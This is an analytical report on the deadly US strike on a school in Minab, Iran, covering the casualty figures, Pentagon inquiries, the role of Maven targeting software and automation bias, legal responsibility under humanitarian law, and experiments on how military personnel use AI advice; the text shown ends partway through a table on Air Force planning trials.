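The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives this breakdown and adds that 73 of the pupils were boys and 47 were girls, although many reports describe a girls' school. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and matched children to parents who also died, recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

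A total of about 157 dead is now the best supported, because the prosecutor's breakdown and Airwars' list of names differ by only one. Higher figures include at least 165 from Just Security and at least 175 from Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

### The inquiries

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database. A US official confirmed the finding to The Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By June, Trump was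 saying "nobody did that on purpose". As of late September, the military had still not formally accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when Bloomberg last reported on it in mid-October 2026, and it does not appear to have done so since. According to Crust News' summary, the report had been nearly finished for months, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Lawmakers had demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

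CNN also reported that month on the intelligence review that normally follows such a mistake. Crust News writes that nobody had ordered one, while The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes it as delayed. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from looking into it. Such a review could have shown how the record stayed wrong for a decade and whether other records had the same fault.

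The UN mission concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It found no evidence of military use, and reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Washington did not reply to the mission's three letters, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission could not examine American officers' records or question them, so its findings about what they knew are weaker than its findings about the building and the explosions.

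*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynet, says that according to the mission, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody had assessed the site recently and still missed the school. But the other accounts do not mention a commander, and they trace the error to the old record of the base.

### Did people make this mistake without AI?

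*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in March, bases its argument on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound was a deliberate target, which analysts would have selected in advance from intelligence and satellite photographs. It had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so it had little reason to use AI to find a base it had known about for years.

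Reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that software would probably have avoided this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

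The dates support part of Albergotti's argument. The building was no longer part of the base by 2016, and the analyst wrote the note in 2019. The Army first tried Palantir's Maven Smart System in August 2020, so the software cannot have caused the database entry to become outdated. But it could still have affected whether anyone noticed the error in February 2026, and Albergotti wrote before the reports about what Central Command's staff expected of the software.

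The early official statements are also less clear than Klare's headline. He writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Both statements could be true if Maven had only retrieved and ranked an old record that people had approved years before. AI would then have helped put the school on the day's list without itself misidentifying it.

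### Fewer people and a faster campaign

Crootof, a law professor writing in Lawfare, considers the question of whether a human or a machine made the error a distraction. She thinks the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed, and that AI can spread the results of bad data faster and more widely. She points to a programme to reduce civilian harm that began in 2022, for which the Pentagon hired about 166 people. The programme was based partly on a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon dropped the programme's policies and eliminated the posts.

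The officials Bloomberg cited also named these cuts as a cause. Erfan writes that fewer than 20 civilian-protection staff remained across the whole department, and that Central Command's team, by then down to one person, did not review the Minab site before the strike. Even the original team of ten could not have checked every target for the first day, but they could have started weeks earlier with fixed sites in towns. A former base building with its own street entrance would have been a sensible one to check.

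The staff cuts cannot explain everything, because the unconnected databases and the unread note predate Hegseth's time in office. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He also said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

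Central Command could also have asked outside agencies to vet the target, an optional step. A former senior intelligence official told the same newspaper that it would be unthinkable to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command asked for it. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian protection, believes that nobody verified whether the site was still military or had civilians in it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

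Speed is harder to assess as a cause. The school was a fixed site that staff could have examined at any time in the previous ten years, so the pace of the first day did not create the error, though it may have removed the last chance to find it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff had far less time to settle their targets than in earlier wars, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

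### Relying on Maven to catch old data

The officials cited by Bloomberg gave the software a larger role in the strike than Crootof did. They listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and the staff cuts, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates their account. Their most specific claim is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, which it did not do for Minab.

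Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. An officer who sees all that material on one screen may assume that the software has compared the sources, and move on to the next target if nothing looks wrong. This would be an error of omission caused by automation bias.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company may well be right about what it had agreed to provide, but that does not answer the officials' point. Staff can still rely on a safeguard that does not exist, and this is more dangerous if their commanders have cut the people who used to do the checking.

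CNN's reporting makes the overreliance explanation less certain. Three sources told the network that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If one of them concerned the Minab record, staff disregarded a warning rather than trusting a system that gave none.

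The accounts may describe different software, since the target-development platform may not be Maven. They may also describe different people, some of whom dismissed alerts while others, later in the process, saw none and assumed there was no problem. Or the alerts may have been so common that officers had stopped reading them. A warning about a record's age does little to single out a school if half the records in an old database carry the same warning.

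All of the sources have an interest in the answer. Palantir wants to protect its product, and officers may prefer to blame software rather than their own checks. Officials who worked on the inquiry are better informed than most, but they spoke anonymously about a document that outsiders cannot read. The Pentagon's logs and interviews would be much better evidence.

| What the Pentagon's records might show | What it would suggest |
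|---|---|
| The aim point came from an old war plan, and reviewers approved it without using Maven | Human error in which AI played little part |
| Commanders skipped vetting or refused requests for more time so as to keep up with Maven's lists | An institutional failure that AI made faster |
| Reviewers could have opened recent imagery but did not, because Maven displayed no warning | Overreliance on the software |
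| Somebody dismissed an alert on the Minab record | Pressure or habit, and not misplaced trust in Maven |
| Equally many outdated targets got through in earlier campaigns without Maven | An old weakness that the software did not worsen |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The evidence is strongest for the outdated record and the failure to correct it, which several independent news investigations have reported. The claim about overreliance is plausible and comes from people close to the inquiry, but it concerns only "some" staff, and it is not known whether any of them handled this target.

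### Why several checks can miss the same error

The school was on a target list that analysts maintained and lawyers reviewed, and officers were supposed to check it again shortly before the strike. The chance that all of them would miss a school depends on where each of them got their information.

Suppose a set of target folders contains 1,000 errors and two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the first reviewer leaves 100 errors and the second leaves 10 of those, or 1% of the original total.

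Now suppose that both reviewers check the folder against the same database. Of the 1,000 errors, 900 are slips such as mistyped coordinates, which do not match the database. The other 100 come from outdated entries in the database itself. Each reviewer catches all 900 slips and misses the other 100 errors. Each still misses 10% of the errors, but the second reviewer finds nothing that the first one missed, so 100 errors remain instead of ten. All of them involve places that have changed since someone last updated their records. More reviewers using the same database would not find these errors either.

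Minab resembles the second case. Albergotti's sources said that lawyers would have removed the building from the list if they had known it was a school. But a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in a folder can apply the law correctly and still miss the error. An officer who checks that the coordinates match the building in the database confirms only that the missile is aimed at that building. The crew of a ship or submarine that launches a Tomahawk cannot see the target. Software that retrieves the same record and places it on a map adds a step but no new information about the building.

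An independent check could have come from the 2019 note, a recent photograph, a local business directory or a civilian-protection officer whose job was to question the record. The note was in an unconnected system, and no such officer reviewed the site. If anyone looked at a recent photograph or searched the internet, the strike still went ahead.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command has also added more intelligence from public sources and stricter procedures for updating planned targets before commanders approve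 them. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

This is an independent check only if Maven uses sources that the earlier reviews did not. Re-examining an entry with the same database and the same old photograph would repeat those reviews faster. A comparison with new imagery, maps and business listings could have caught the Minab error. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted software to compare entries automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Adding open-source intelligence is therefore the most promising change, provided that analysts or software consult it for every target.

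Such a tool could also save a great deal of work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites. Software that uses outside sources flags nine of them, along with 5% of the 990 correct targets, or about 50. Analysts then have to study 59 sites instead of 1,000. But analysts who once gave every target at least a brief look may skip the unflagged ones, including the tenth civilian site, especially if they have come to expect Maven to find the problems.

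Flags also help only if someone acts on them. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored existing warnings, and more alerts would not help a headquarters that is unwilling to delay its strikes. Requiring a named officer to resolve each flag before a strike is approved would make flags harder to ignore. The reported changes do not include such a rule or restore the civilian-protection staff the Pentagon cut.

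Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. In 2019 an analyst discovered that the building had changed, but recorded it where the people choosing targets never looked. If an analyst using Maven now discovers that a barracks has become a clinic, somebody has to change the official entry by hand. Otherwise the database will still list a barracks, and planners may use the old entry again in the next war plan.

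## Responsibility for an AI-assisted strike that goes wrong

Many lawyers think the United States broke the law when it struck the Minab school, but they disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. In April 2026 more than 100 US-based experts stated that the attack probably violated international humanitarian law (IHL), and that it could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless (quoted in Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). A state owes reparation for any IHL violation its forces commit, but a person can be imprisoned only if the violation is also a crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) gives the example of refusing to let prisoners of war have musical instruments, which is a violation but not a crime.

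### The treaties and courts that apply

The United States is a party to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare. It has not ratified the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which contains the most detailed rules on attacks. However, it accepts the Protocol's duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, as Ukraine did years before joining, but the prosecutor could then investigate Iranian officials too. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that consent to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced it was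 leaving the friendship treaty under which Iran had sued it.

That leaves national courts. The American War Crimes Act has no time limit for crimes that cause death, so a future administration could prosecute. Some other countries could also try Americans who travel there. Rona argues that the Act covers the Minab strike because the Act incorporates a Hague rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. But schools are not on that list, and another article of the same Hague rules mentions education, which suggests that the drafters would have listed schools if they had meant to include them.

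### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on time and resources. A platoon under fire from a farmhouse can do little more than look through binoculars, but staff who have had a building on file for a decade can order a new photograph. To prove a breach, an investigator has to identify a check that somebody could have made but did not. At Minab there were several, including consulting recent satellite imagery and the analyst's note from 2019. Rona thinks the attack almost certainly breached this duty, and Just Security finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with it.

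A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst has strengthened that case. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) relays his account from a Sky documentary. He said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. On that schedule, staff should have reviewed the Minab building at least once after it stopped being part of the base in 2016. He also said that analysts routinely warned their superiors about neglected records, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one man's testimony, but the agency's files could confirm or refute it.

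American rules leave more room for honest mistakes. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, people must decide in good faith based on the information available to them, and a mistaken strike does not by itself breach the duty of precaution. On its own, this standard would reward a force for collecting little information. Kumar notes that other states, including France and Australia, avoid this problem by interpreting the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings before an attack.

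The other two rules on attacks, distinction and proportionality, apply less clearly to Minab. According to Just Security, any strike on a civilian building violates distinction on its face. The United States, however, excuses reasonable mistakes, and Rona doubts that a good-faith error breaches the rule. Proportionality hardly applies, because officers who believed the building was a naval facility may have expected no civilian deaths to weigh against the military advantage.

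### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Lawyers often trace this standard to the case of General Lothar Rendulic, who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were close behind him. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had judged the situation honestly as it appeared to him. In 2003, in the Galić case, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added that a commander must make "reasonable use" of the information available, so an officer cannot avoid blame by not reading the target folder.

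Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision-support software may reduce a commander's judgement to arithmetic. Armed forces already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a limit on the number of civilian deaths expected from an attack. If software predicts three deaths and the limit is five, an officer may approve the strike without asking whether three deaths are excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The file would then contain a careful calculation, even though nobody had made the judgement that proportionality requires.

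Woodcock and Dorsey add that speed could change the standard for judging carelessness. They cite reports that American forces recently attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that the Pentagon wants to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If most commanders start working at that pace, one accused of carelessness can argue that it is normal practice.

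Following usual practice should not be a defence, because usual practice can be unreasonable. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no reliable radios for weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the judges still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. Judges could apply the same reasoning to target approval. Software might even make the standard for reasonable conduct stricter, because checking a building against new imagery is more feasible when a program can do it in seconds. But no court appears to have ruled on an AI-assisted strike, so for now the armed forces' own lawyers are interpreting the standard.

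### Recklessness and the UN finding

An officer who fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed is negligent, while one who notices a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless. An officer who sees a warning that a record is ten years old, next to a photograph showing a football pitch, and approves the strike to stay on schedule is probably reckless. One who saw neither the warning nor the photograph would be at most negligent.

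Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the court. The Galić judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge, and according to Just Security, the known facts of Minab fall well short of that. The American military usually takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Rona, who helped draft the ICC's definitions of crimes, says states left failure to take precautions off the court's list of crimes because they thought the duty too vague to punish. The Asser Institute replies that a gross failure to verify can still be evidence of recklessness, and considers the failure at Minab so apparent that the targeteers could hardly deny accepting the risk. But the officers may not have looked, in which case the school would not have been obvious to them.

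The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found recklessness. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes, Tehran crackdown* (2026) reports that the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's status to be more than simple negligence, and concluded that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission found "reasonable grounds" to classify the strike as an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, which is a war crime. It acknowledged that it lacked the American evidence, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies.

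Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning but says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully.

The word "indiscriminate" is part of the difficulty. It describes an attack not directed at a specific military objective, and lawyers normally use it when attackers do not care what they hit. But the Minab missiles hit the building that officers had chosen. Woodcock and Dorsey respond that choosing targets from information known to be outdated arguably shows reckless disregard for civilians. The Protocol's definition of the crime is narrower because it requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm.

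It is also unclear whose awareness the mission meant, because it attributed awareness to the United States, and a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person was aware. The analyst in 2019 knew that the building had changed but did not approve the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have heard of the note. Their combined knowledge can show that the institution failed without showing that any one of them was reckless. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after civilians die. Clarity about Minab would require knowing what the officers saw, which the Pentagon has not published.

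### What a case against each actor would need

The most realistic charge against an analyst is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to show that the analyst had a duty to check the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But Just Security notes that the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, and many intelligence analysts are civilians. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note would have a good defence, unless the job also included correcting the official database.

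The approving commander could face the same charge. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would need evidence that the commander saw a sign of substantial risk, such as an alert or a request for more time, and approved the strike anyway. The later missiles need a separate investigation. If somebody learned what the first one had hit and could still have stopped the others, failing to do so would be a further breach. The crew that launched the missiles would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful, because an order to hit a naval building is not manifestly unlawful in the way that an order to kill prisoners is.

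Under command responsibility, senior commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. Rona says this covers a commander who knew or should have known of the crimes, while Just Security says the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. The Rome Statute applies the first test to military commanders and the second to civilian superiors. An admiral would therefore face the "should have known" test, while a defence secretary could argue for the more lenient one unless he had effectively acted as a military commander.

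Both tests require a crime by a subordinate. If the subordinates were all merely careless, command responsibility does not apply, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the senior leaders themselves were reckless. Evidence might include a warning that cutting staff or speeding up approvals would lead to strikes on civilian sites. Rona thinks policymakers may be easier to prosecute than the people who carried out the strike, and mentions Defense Secretary Hegseth's contempt for "stupid rules of engagement". But a prosecutor would have to link such remarks to a change in the rules that led to this attack.

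The case against the state is the simplest because it requires proof that American forces violated the law, but not that any individual is guilty. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. This is hard to enforce, since no international court has jurisdiction and the United States can veto action by the UN Security Council. States sometimes settle, however. The United States had not punished anyone on the Vincennes, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability.

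The software company is the hardest to hold responsible. The ICC tries individuals, not companies, and to be convicted of assisting a war crime, an executive would at least have to know that the software was helping somebody commit one. American law shields contractors that follow government specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. Families of passengers on Flight 655 sued the companies that built Aegis, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because the deaths resulted from combat. Even proof that Palantir had hidden a defect in Maven might therefore not be enough for victims' families to win. The Pentagon could have a claim if the company had promised checks that the software did not perform.

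### The Kunduz hospital

American forces hit a hospital by mistake in 2015 without any such AI, and nobody stood trial. On 3 October a gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command's investigation, published the following April, found that the crew was looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew chose the nearest large building that fitted the description and sent its coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had access to the list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

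Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands and retraining, which Kumar calls minimal. The inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not consider this a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", a position that excludes reckless ones. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent investigation by a standing international commission, but neither the American nor the Afghan government gave the required consent. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed.

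The Pentagon chose the same type of inquiry for Minab. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that it is administrative, not criminal. A commander sets the questions, and the investigating officer can recommend discipline but must refer evidence of a crime to criminal investigators. A study of more than 200 such inquiries, which the article's two authors worked on, found that the military rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site. A general from outside Central Command is leading the Minab inquiry, but Kumar found that earlier inquiries, from the embassy bombing in Belgrade in 1999 to a strike in Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, did not investigate possible war crimes.

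### How much of the problem is new?

The requirement of intent, the lack of a court and the habit of self-investigation all predate AI. But the Kunduz investigators could identify the crew who chose the building and the staff who missed the match. Woodcock and Dorsey expect it to become harder to identify those responsible as software filters and combines information, because investigators may struggle to establish what each person could have known.

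Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and user may be unable to do so, and blaming them would be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that it might behave unexpectedly, the commander did not order the killing, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

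His argument applies better to autonomous weapons than to Maven, whose users approve each target. The law scholar Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that even with autonomous weapons, a person decides to use the weapon and can be held accountable for that decision. For example, a commander can be held accountable for sending a drone that cannot recognise surrender into an area where soldiers are giving up.

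Schmitt's reply works less well when errors are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 targets that software recommends is a civilian site. The risk in any single strike is 0.1%, which a court might not call substantial. That error rate would produce about 13 mistaken strikes over 13,000 targets, which is about as many targets as American forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The leaders who fielded the software could be almost certain that some mistaken strikes would happen, even though no officer approving a single target would have taken a large risk. An error-prone paper file would create the same problem, but a headquarters working from paper would get through far fewer targets.

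Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different danger, that the wrong person takes the blame. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and its designers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

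The Patriot losses partly fit her description, since an Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer who had not realised that his order would launch a missile. The Vincennes case does not, because nobody was punished. An analyst using Maven would be exposed to prosecution, because dereliction of duty is the easiest charge to prove and no other act is as easy to find as the analyst's click. Charging the analyst would be unfair if superiors allowed 14 seconds for each target, but not if the analyst had time and ignored a clear warning.

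Crootof, who blamed the Pentagon's targeting process for the Minab strike, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks. Under the 2022 proposal, a family in Minab would have to show only that an American missile killed their child.

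States would have to agree to such a system, and those that bomb most would have the least reason to agree. The payments might also deter very little. At $150,000 per victim, the lower rate in the Flight 655 settlement, 157 deaths would cost about $24 million, a small sum in a war. Unless discipline or prosecution accompanied the payments, war torts would therefore help bereaved families more than they would improve the accuracy of later target lists.

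### The records an investigator would need

An investigator cannot assign responsibility without knowing what the software displayed and what people did with it. Central Command could not tell Airwars whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. For each target, the military would have to keep the inputs with their dates, the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the time each person spent reviewing it, and every change or dismissed alert. It would also have to keep the version of the software it used, because an updated version might give a different answer.

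Suppose a log shows that at 09:14:05 the software displayed a database entry from 2013 with a warning about its age. The analyst dismissed the warning six seconds later, opened no photograph and forwarded the target at 09:14:20. On these facts alone, the analyst appears to be at fault. If a superior had also ordered the analyst to clear 240 waiting targets within the hour, leaving 15 seconds for each, the superior should answer for that order. If instead the software gave no warning and did not display a recent photograph it had, the investigator should question the developers and the officials who accepted the product.

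Such logs can show that an analyst spent ten minutes on a target without showing whether the analyst looked at the right photograph. They also record an operator's clicks but not the meeting in which a general doubled the daily quota, so an investigator who had only the logs would tend to blame the operator, as Elish warns. The military should therefore also keep the orders that set deadlines and staffing, any warnings that analysts sent up the chain of command, and a record of what happened when somebody refused to approve a target.

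## Experiments on how soldiers use machine advice

Experiments can test whether soldiers in general trust software too much, which the records of a single strike cannot show. Experimenters give many people the same decision and vary where the advice comes from or whether it is right. Such studies can detect both automation bias (relying too much on a machine) and algorithm aversion (relying too little). So far they have found less blind deference than many critics of targeting software expect, but none followed soldiers through a real campaign.

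### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The usual baseline is a survey of the general public, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). It tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the features were partly or entirely hidden.

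In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and participants could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. Harder pictures raised the rate by about three percentage points.

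However, changing an answer could be reasonable, because participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. The survey therefore measures willingness to take advice better than it measures automation bias.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

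When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes courses on AI, may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The estimates adjust for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested.

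The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept a first answer that the algorithm had confirmed. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, the algorithm had agreed with the cadet in about 200 of their 229 "rejections".

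### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler later built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions about strikes. Their paper *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a design in which participants judge intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. They published the results in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026).

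Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users more of the information behind a recommendation. For example, a basic system might only mark a house as a militant's home and estimate three civilian deaths, while an explainable one might also display the intercepted call and phone location that led to the recommendation. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security expert Schneier (2026), is more cautious, stating that the features reduced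 aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice.

Greater willingness to approve a strike is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. If a militant has given his old phone to his brother, showing the phone's location would make the software's mistake more convincing. It is also unclear whether the participants in the experiment trusted the software too little or the human analysts too much.

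Senior American officers express similar caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, and if people kept some control over it. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who favours human control in a questionnaire may still approve a long list of targets without checking them.

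### A shooting simulation in Australia

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study funded by the Australian Army, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips each. The trainees played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. They were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and the rest had labels like those image-recognition software produces, which named the objects on the screen correctly or incorrectly.

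The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. The object the stranger was holding mattered much more. In one set of clips, the study's coefficients imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot a person they should have spared. Correct labels made no detectable difference even in the camera clips.

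Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels because they had been warned that the labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. In a second set of clips, trainees were right about 95% of the time, which left little room for the labels to help. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

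This result is a problem for both sides of the debate about military AI, because advice that soldiers ignore can neither save civilians when it is right nor mislead the soldiers when it is wrong. The result may not apply to officers at a headquarters, who often cannot see the target and have only the information on the screen.

### The Air Force's AI-written battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools in three trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers built the tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working alone. Breaking Defense reported that in the first trial the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and produced three times as many valid solutions.

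| Trial | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable | Under a minute; 97% usable for the best system |

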